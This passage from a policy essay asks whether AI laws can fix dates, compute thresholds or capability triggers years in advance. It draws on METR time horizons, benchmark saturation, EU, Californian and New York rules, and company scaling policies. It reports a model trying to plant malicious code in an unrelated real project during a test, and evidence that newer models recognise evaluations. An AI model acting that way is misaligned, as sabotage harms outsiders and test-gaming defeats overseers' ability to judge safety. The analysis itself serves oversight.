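The last figure is not a reliable estimate, since models were not improving that fast in 2021 and may not sustain that rate for three more years. But even in the two-year row, the two rates give very different results. A model that starts with a horizon of one working week would reach eleven weeks at the slower rate and about two years at the faster one. A drafter who relied on the long-run trend when METR first published it, in March 2025, would have planned for eleven weeks.

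Small errors in the rate also compound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, including on tasks that no person finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That is reassuring about the trend, but changing a 3.6-month doubling time by up to 10% either way puts two-year growth anywhere between 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Those times are least reliable for long tasks. In the suite that METR released in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. Faisal reports that most of the times in the newest suite are also estimates.

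Equal multiples don't mean equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially. GPT-4, released in March 2023 in the middle of the AI Act negotiations, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5, released within a week of the general-purpose rules beginning to apply, had a horizon 34 times as long. But much of that gain lies between 4 and 30 minutes, so the multiple overstates the real improvement.

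### What a hundredfold gain means for risk

It doesn't mean a hundredfold gain in danger. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model that shows why. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps and an AI model gets each step wrong with probability ε. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n, so it succeeds half the time at a length of about 0.69/ε steps. To extend its horizon a hundredfold, a model's error rate only has to fall from, say, 1% per step to 0.01%. The effect depends heavily on how long the task is:

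| Steps in the task | Success with 1% errors | Success with 0.01% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

The improvement adds almost nothing for someone who wants a scam email, because the weaker model could already write one. A break-in that takes a thousand correct steps goes from practically impossible to likely. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so their steps aren't independent and the percentages are only illustrations. Still, the percentages suggest that some harms would hardly change during a two-year phase-in, while others could go from negligible to serious. The horizon also doesn't measure whether a model would attempt the harm, who has access to the model, or how good the defences are.

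METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with clear instructions and a program can usually check the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, models' horizons on employees' real tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates would predict. Naam acknowledges that some of the employees' requests may have been impossible for anyone, but such requests would have to be very common to explain a gap that large.

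If Naam is right, the hundredfold figure greatly overstates how much AI will change ordinary office work in two years. A regulator concerned with cyberattacks can take less comfort from this, because an attacker can pick a well-defined target, try as often as necessary and see at once whether an attempt worked. Those conditions are close to the ones in METR's tests, some of which are cybersecurity tasks.

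### Two years in the car market

Between 2021 and 2025, the battery-electric share of new cars in the EU grew at a rate that would double it in a little over four years. Battery packs cost over 90% less in 2025 than in 2010, so their price halved roughly every four years. At its recent pace, the electric car share grows by about 40% in two years, compared with elevenfold or a hundredfold for AI time horizons. The comparison is a little unfair, because a market share cannot exceed 100% and a time horizon has no upper limit.

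The car rule also depended less on predicting the pace of change correctly. If lawmakers misjudged how quickly buyers would switch to electric cars, the date could be too early or needlessly late, but the zero-gram limit would still make sense because an electric car from 2021 would meet it in 2035.

### Tests age too

An AI law that requires evaluations relies on tests, which can become outdated before the law does. METR, a leading AI evaluator, released an expanded set of tasks in January 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated. On 8 May, a little over three months after the release, METR added a notice that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

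Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models, often become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the point where a test no longer reliably separates the best models from each other. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that this happens because models master the easy questions first, so fewer and fewer questions reveal any difference between models. As a result, a regulator can learn less from a benchmark's scores every year, even if the scores are correct.

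The effect of saturation on a law depends on what the test is for. If developers must pass a safety test before release, eventually every model passes and the test no longer blocks any releases. If a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge triggers extra safeguards, eventually every new model triggers them, and regulators can't tell from the scores which models need the most attention. Saturation can also be good news. If a test measures what it is supposed to, a full score means that AI has mastered the task, so a regulator could welcome every model passing a safety test if it still trusted the test.

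Evaluators can write harder tests, but doing so is becoming difficult. The tasks that are still hard for models often require judgment, both to complete and to mark. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Because there are only a few such tasks, each marked by people, nobody can say with much confidence how fast models are improving at them.

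Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. No harm resulted, but in October the UK's AI Security Institute examined the incident because it wanted to know whether other models would do the same (AISI, 2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, in none. A regulator using a pass mark would approve the newer models. But Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that its behaviour might be under test, and the newer Anthropic models considered this far more often. Järviniemi and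 colleagues therefore can't say whether the models had become safer or only better at recognising the test.

A questionnaire would have been even less useful. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when they let it carry on with its task. A legislator writing in 2021, when people mostly used language models to produce text, might well have thought it sensible to test a model by asking it about harmful acts.

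### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Since about 2011, Gary Marchant, an American law professor, has written about a "pacing problem", in which technology advances faster than the law can follow. A faster legislature would solve Marchant's problem but only part of Collingridge's, because legislators who act quickly may still not know what to require.

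When the EU set its 2035 deadline, it understood cars well, but factories, filling stations and many jobs depended on petrol. AI is closer to the opposite situation. Developers replace their models within months, so changing how they build them should still be relatively easy, but nobody knows which tests will matter in 2030. Waiting also makes change harder, because every year more businesses come to depend on the current way of building models.

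A date set years ahead can help with both halves of the dilemma. Firms learn of an obligation while they can still adapt cheaply, and regulators gain time to find out what it should require. This works only if the law leaves the requirements open or lets somebody change them before the date.

### Which duties age slowly

Some rules stay useful even when AI changes quickly. If a 2021 law had required developers to report any case in which their system attacked people outside its assigned task, it would have covered the Mythos 5 incident five years later. The AI Act's requirements on documentation, data and human oversight also date from the 2021 proposal. The EU postponed them in 2026, but not because ChatGPT had made them pointless.

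Named tests and fixed numbers are much more fragile. Sorting the main candidates for an AI law by how they are likely to age gives roughly this:

| Duty | Ages | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Slowly | The trigger is harm, whatever kind of system caused it |
| Keep records of training and testing | Slowly | Investigators need them for any kind of model |
| Let outside evaluators test before release | Slowly | The tests can change while the duty stays the same |
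| Test for listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons | At a medium pace | The listed dangers remain, but the list may miss new ones |
| Have a person review the system's decisions | At a medium pace | A person can check ten decisions a day but not ten thousand |
| Reach a set score on a named test | Fast | Models saturate the test or recognise it |
| Add safeguards above a fixed amount of training compute | Fast | Falling costs and better methods change what the number means |

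Some of these placements are debatable. Human review probably belongs lower for AI agents, which take long series of actions faster than any reviewer can follow, than for a program that ranks job applicants. Even a duty to allow outside testing can include a number that becomes outdated. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon, so a law that gave evaluators ten days would already be too tight, and longer tasks could increase the time needed.

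Slow-ageing duties last partly because they are vague, which is their bigger weakness. A requirement to test a model "adequately" will never be outdated, but a developer could try to satisfy it with a benchmark that every model passes. Somebody has to keep deciding what counts as adequate. For high-risk systems, the EU left that job to the standards bodies, which is reasonable in principle because they can revise a technical document without reopening the law. But they published their first standard about 41 months after the Commission's request, longer than the 39 months Parliament and the Council needed to get the whole AI Act from proposal to entry into force.

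## Can a law fix a computing or capability threshold years ahead?

A gram of CO2 per kilometre will mean the same in 2035 as it did in 2023, and a limit of zero stays zero even if the laboratory test changes. AI legislators have no equivalent measure. Most have used training compute, and 10^25 FLOP will still be the same amount of arithmetic in 2035. But CO2 is the pollutant itself, while compute is an input developers use to get a capable model, and they get more capability from the same amount every year. A compute threshold is more like a limit on engine size, because engineers keep getting more power out of a two-litre engine.

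The harms a law aims to prevent also stay the same over time. New York's AI law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people in a single incident, and such an incident will be as bad in 2035 as it is now. But a regulator can only count casualties afterwards, so a law meant to prevent them needs something to measure before a model is released.

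### What the EU, California and New York chose

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model can fall into this category in two ways. It can have "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools and benchmarks, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high impact capabilities, so that people don't have to argue about capabilities each time.

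A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, the developer has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk. Arguing that the threshold is out of date is presumably not enough.

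The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which is much quicker than amending the law. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds that the threshold should change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. In July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10^25.

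The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act also provides for yearly advice on whether to update these definitions, but legislators would have to pass any changes.

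New York took longer to reach the same numbers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the state legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and she signed amendments on 27 March 2026. She had complained that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

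The original version of New York's RAISE Act applied only to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Dropping the cost test was probably wise. Chips get cheaper, so a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million, and the law would have stopped covering models of that size even though they were no safer.

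The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* splits the duties by revenue, as California does. A start-up that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but earns almost nothing must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. Only a developer with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, a new state office will report every year and can recommend updates to the law.

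| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for the heavier duties | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Dangerous model below the threshold | The Commission can still designate it | Not covered | Not covered |
| How the number changes | Delegated act | Amendment, with yearly advice | Amendment, with yearly recommendations from 2028 |

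An outdated compute threshold is a bigger problem in the American laws than in the EU's. In the EU, the threshold only affects who has to prove what, and the Commission can still apply the rules to a dangerous model trained with less compute. In California and New York, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law regardless of what it can do.

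President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, already used the American threshold of 10^26 in October 2023. New York will start applying the same threshold more than three years later.

### More models cross the threshold every year

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute by outside estimates, roughly twice the threshold the EU later chose. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50 times the EU threshold.

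Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that this growth would push between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

Actual counts are incomplete. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models above the EU threshold and another 22 that might be, but it stops in mid-2025. The 33 models average about 14 a year since GPT-4. Reaching even the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range would take about 20 a year after mid-2025, which seems plausible if the number of new models keeps growing.

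The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models above the American threshold when California passed its law. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 would exceed it by the start of 2027, when New York's law takes effect, and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure could be 61 if investment stalls or 528 if it booms.

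Outsiders can't check these counts precisely, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from hardware, training time or benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure. A regulator therefore depends on developers to report honestly, at least for models near the threshold.

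### The same ability takes less compute

Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r every year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now / r^t

With r = 3, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, in three years. A developer could then use far less compute than the EU threshold to reproduce the abilities of a model that once exceeded it.

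To measure r, researchers typically pick a level of ability, find later models that reached it with less compute, and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) requires only three such models for each line. Estimates of r vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates that all fall between about 3 and 4 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and adds that his answer might change from day to day.

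The highest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, covers only how much less compute developers need to match an ability that some earlier model already had. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates about 2.1× per year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute after three years for what takes 10^25 now | Years until it takes less than 10^23 |
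|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 1.1 × 10^24 | 6.2 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 10^22 | 2.0 |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1.1 |

The last column uses 10^23 because, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a language model counts as general-purpose only above that amount. A model below it would normally be exempt from even the EU's basic rules for general-purpose models.

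The bottom row is hard to believe. It implies that a good gaming graphics card, which can do very roughly 10^14 operations a second, could train a model as capable as GPT-4 in about five days. The compute needed to match an old ability may well have fallen 60-fold a year at times recently, but it is unlikely to keep falling that fast for three more years. If it did, thresholds would be pointless. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governing AI through compute would become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

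There is some evidence that the compute needed for a fixed ability is falling more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help large training runs more than small ones. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from companies making their training runs bigger. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Ho calls extending them to 10^23 heroic.

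The cost of using AI, which is a separate measure, is also falling. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for a few hundredths of a cent.

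These prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and they cover running a model, not training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but attributes only about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. Putting 13 into the formula above would give 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, which is about 80 times too low if training progress is actually threefold a year.

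### Should the number go up or down?

Regulators would have to correct these two kinds of drift in opposite directions. They would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year, from 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^27 after three years, to keep covering only the largest models. Covering the same abilities would mean lowering it to 3.7 × 10^23 over the same three years. The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so regulators can't sensibly update the current one until they decide what it is for.

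The AI Act is a bit muddled about whether its threshold should rise or fall over time. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also describes the aim as singling out the most advanced models. Both suggest raising the threshold. But Recital 111 gives better algorithms as a reason to adjust it, and if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities, that is a reason to lower it. Article 51 allows changes in either direction.

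If the Commission does nothing, rebutting the presumption should get easier every year. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can already argue that the model is far from the most advanced. The Commission might then spend much of its time on companies that want to leave the category.

Lowering the compute threshold would cover far more models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, most of them presumably harmless, compared with roughly 30 above 10^25.

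Models with GPT-4's abilities can be trained with less and less compute, but lawmakers don't need to keep lowering thresholds to cover them, because people have used such models since 2023 without a catastrophe. New abilities are a greater concern. Suppose a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027 produces the first model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, another developer could get the same ability in 2030 with 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's presumption would still cover that model, but the laws in California and New York would not. If it falls tenfold each year, the model would need only 10^24 FLOP, which is below all three thresholds. A low threshold therefore stays useful for longer, but it also covers many models that don't need attention.

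### What training compute misses

The argument so far is based on the assumption that training compute determines a model's ability, with some allowance for efficiency. That was roughly right in 2023 but is less accurate now, because developers have found other ways to make models more capable.

One way to help a model solve harder problems without more training compute is to let it reason for longer when someone uses it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Arden Berg concluded in 2025 that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. A regulator who knows only a model's training compute can't tell how capable the model becomes when a customer pays for an hour of reasoning instead of a second.

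Developers have also shifted effort from the main training run to later stages, such as reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier, but GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. A threshold set at GPT-4.5's training compute would probably not have covered GPT-5. New York's 10^26 threshold includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers can't leave those stages out of the count, but this doesn't help if a better model uses less compute in total.

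Distillation may be the biggest gap in a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability with far less compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. If a model took 10^26 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25, a copy distilled as efficiently would take about 3 × 10^24 and fall below it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below the threshold, although OpenAI is one of the best-equipped companies in the world.

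The EU has partly anticipated this. Under Recital 111, compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward a model's training compute. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines also treat a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as a general-purpose model. But the variant is then subject only to the basic rules, unless it meets the higher threshold for systemic risk or the Commission decides that the systemic-risk duties apply.

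### A cheap first filter

Legislators still use compute despite these problems, and the standard defence comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then relying on other evidence, especially evaluations, to decide which safeguards each model needs. Compute suits the first step because a developer can estimate it before training begins, a regulator can check it against records of chips and electricity, and more compute still tends to produce a more capable model. Evaluations can't replace this filter because developers can test a model only after training it, when someone could already steal it.

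*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that much of the criticism is reasonable but gives a similar reason for keeping the thresholds: they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, "albeit imperfectly".

Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that small models often outperform much larger ones. In her view, legislators who set a compute threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

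Heim and Koessler could accept most of Hooker's criticism. A filter is supposed to be crude, and a false alarm does little harm if a short set of tests then clears the model. A miss is more serious because nobody looks at the model again. Hooker's criticism is therefore most damaging where a law has no other way to cover a model below the threshold, as in California and New York. It is weaker against the EU's presumption, provided the Commission has the staff to find dangerous models below 10^25 and designates them.

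The right threshold also depends on what the law first requires of companies that cross it. If they only have to fill in a form and run some standard tests, a regulator can set the threshold low and cover 300 models. If they face months of expensive work, they will fight to raise it, with some justification. Legislators in California and New York chose a high threshold and added a revenue test. The revenue test spares small firms, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with no sales from the heavier duties, regardless of what it has built.

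### Thresholds that follow the largest models

Legislators could avoid fixing a number by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, this threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would rise automatically as larger models are trained. They forecast that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing.

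A relative threshold works only if someone knows the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. It also makes planning harder for other companies. A company that starts training at 6 × 10^25 would expect to be covered, but if a rival finishes a run of 10^27 first, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the company is exempt, even though its model is no safer than before. A rule that depends on what competitors do gives companies little of the certainty that made fixed dates attractive.

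The more serious problem is that a relative threshold stops covering models once the frontier has moved far enough past them. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 today would rise to about 6 × 10^27 in three years. Models with any dangerous ability that developers first reach this year could then fall far below the threshold, while many more developers would be able to build them.

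Relative thresholds still suit duties aimed at dangers nobody has seen yet, because those will probably appear first in the largest models. For example, a law could require developers near the frontier to let outside researchers look for unexpected abilities. For a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, the duty should apply to any model that has the ability, including a small one.

### Measuring the ability itself

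A law could instead define the threshold by what a model can do. New York's definition of catastrophic risk already lists "expert-level assistance" in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. These descriptions should remain useful much longer than a compute threshold of 10^26, because they apply regardless of how much compute went into the model or whether someone distilled it.

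But a description of a capability doesn't specify how to measure it. To apply the first item, an evaluator has to decide who receives the help (a student or a trained biologist), what that person could have done with a search engine alone, and how much improvement counts. The evaluator can't test with a real pathogen, so they also need a harmless substitute and a reason to believe it is similar enough. Two competent evaluators could make these choices differently and reach opposite results for the same model.

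Even with an agreed test, chance can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is success on at least half of 20 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45% would reach it about 41% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 13% of the time. With 200 tasks, those errors shrink to about 9% and well under 1%. But realistic tasks on dangerous subjects are expensive to write, and many need experts to mark them, so evaluators often have closer to 20.

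Adding more tasks to an evaluation doesn't correct errors that all skew the result in the same direction. An evaluation shows what a model managed with the tools and time it had, so the result is a minimum estimate of what it can do. After release, the same model may perform better if someone gives it better software or lets it reason for longer. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, as the experiments with Anthropic's models suggested.

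The falling cost of using AI does matter here, because an evaluator has to choose a budget for each attempt. If $10,000 worth of reasoning is enough to break into a company's network in 2027, a test with a $100 budget would probably find nothing, and few criminals might pay the full price. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, the same attempt would cost about $60 in 2029, with models that anyone can buy. The decline could be slower for attacks, since Roodman measured only benchmarks. But the level of capability that a fixed-budget threshold represents would still change over time, as it does with a compute threshold.

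Someone also has to measure a model's capabilities, and New York leaves most of that to the companies. A large developer must define its own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, assess its models against them, and describe how it uses outside parties to check. Large developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own plan and up to $3 million for later ones, but the law doesn't fix how high the thresholds may be. A cautious company that commits itself to more than a careless rival could therefore be fined for actions that wouldn't violate the rival's plan.

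There is a decent argument for starting this way. Developers know their models best, and a legislature that wrote its own biological test into law in 2026 would probably have picked a bad one. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the New York financial services department's rulemaking powers under the Act as broad, so the state may be able to ask for more detail later. The EU gives public officials a larger role. The Commission can assess a model's capabilities itself, and a scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model. This makes the results easier to compare, but officials then need secure computers, access to the models, and staff who could earn far more at the companies they are checking.

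## Can an obligation begin with an event instead of a date?

The conditional start that EU lawmakers rejected depended on whether companies had the means to comply. A law can instead tie the start to the danger. Holden Karnofsky explained how in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment has this form: if a model has ability X, the developer will hold it back until safeguards Y are in place. Companies can adopt such rules voluntarily, or a regulator can impose them.

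Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. It involves someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model has the ability in question if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably withholds such advice, even from determined users. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it.

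An if-then rule seems to solve both problems with a fixed date. When standards for high-risk AI were late, the EU postponed the rule, whereas under an if-then rule the developer has to postpone the model. Developers don't have to provide safeguards for an ability that no model has, so the obligation can't start years before it is needed. If models improve twice as fast as legislators expected, the obligation starts sooner without an amendment to the law.

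People who disagree about the future can also agree on a rule that begins with an event. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect strict safeguards then, while a sceptic will expect to pay for little more than some testing. The car deadline offered no such compromise, because people faced the same 2035 date whatever they believed about batteries.

It is harder to tell whether an event has happened than whether a date has arrived. For example, deciding whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon takes judgment, and so far the companies selling the models have mostly made that judgment.

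### What companies promised

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Under its first version, OpenAI rated models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four areas of risk. It could release only models rated medium or below after safeguards were applied, and could continue developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind defined the dangerous levels of ability that would trigger safeguards, but decided case by case which safeguards each level required.

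In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments used a summit in Seoul to spread the practice. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists the 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* gives a later total of 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model.

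METR counted 12 of the 20 companies as having published a framework by March 2025, including xAI, which had published a draft. The Seoul commitments used a fixed date to get companies to write event-based rules, and this worked for a little over half of them, even though there was no penalty for missing the date. The date was easy to meet because a company only had to publish a document.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

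Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy often enough to show how such a promise can change over time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Version 3.0 also provides for regular risk reports, a roadmap of safety work and outside review.

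GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

One purpose of these policies was to push companies to develop new technology, much as the Clean Air Act did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, says their first goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A company that has promised not to train past a certain point without better security has a reason to build that security quickly. But in Kleit's model of regulation, a firm invests less when it is more confident of getting relief, and a company that writes its own policy can grant itself relief at any time.

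Judging by the version numbers, there were nine editions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026. Some of this revision is healthy, because it lets a company correct a bad threshold in weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists recent updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a threshold was changed because the new one is better or because it is more convenient for the company.

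*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests asking what rule people would have written a few years ago. It argues that a sensible rule in 2020 would have been to pause if AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have now done such things or come close, so the essay concludes that companies should pause. That goes too far as a general rule, because people in 2020 knew little about how such behaviour would look in practice, and some revisions reflect what researchers have learned since. Still, it would be useful to make companies explain publicly why they no longer accept a threshold that a model has just reached.

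### Who decides that the event has happened?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects capability progress at twice the baseline pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

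Zinner traces the decision through the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, its safety reports and METR's reviews:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice a large acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has happened before |
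| 5 November | METR calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because Anthropic based its decision of 10 November on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

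METR calculated that the earlier figures, from Anthropic's private report, implied an acceleration of 1.97, only 1.5% below the threshold. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risks from the July models were low even if the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. When the evidence is this close, a company that wants to stay below a threshold can usually find a reasonable argument that it has.

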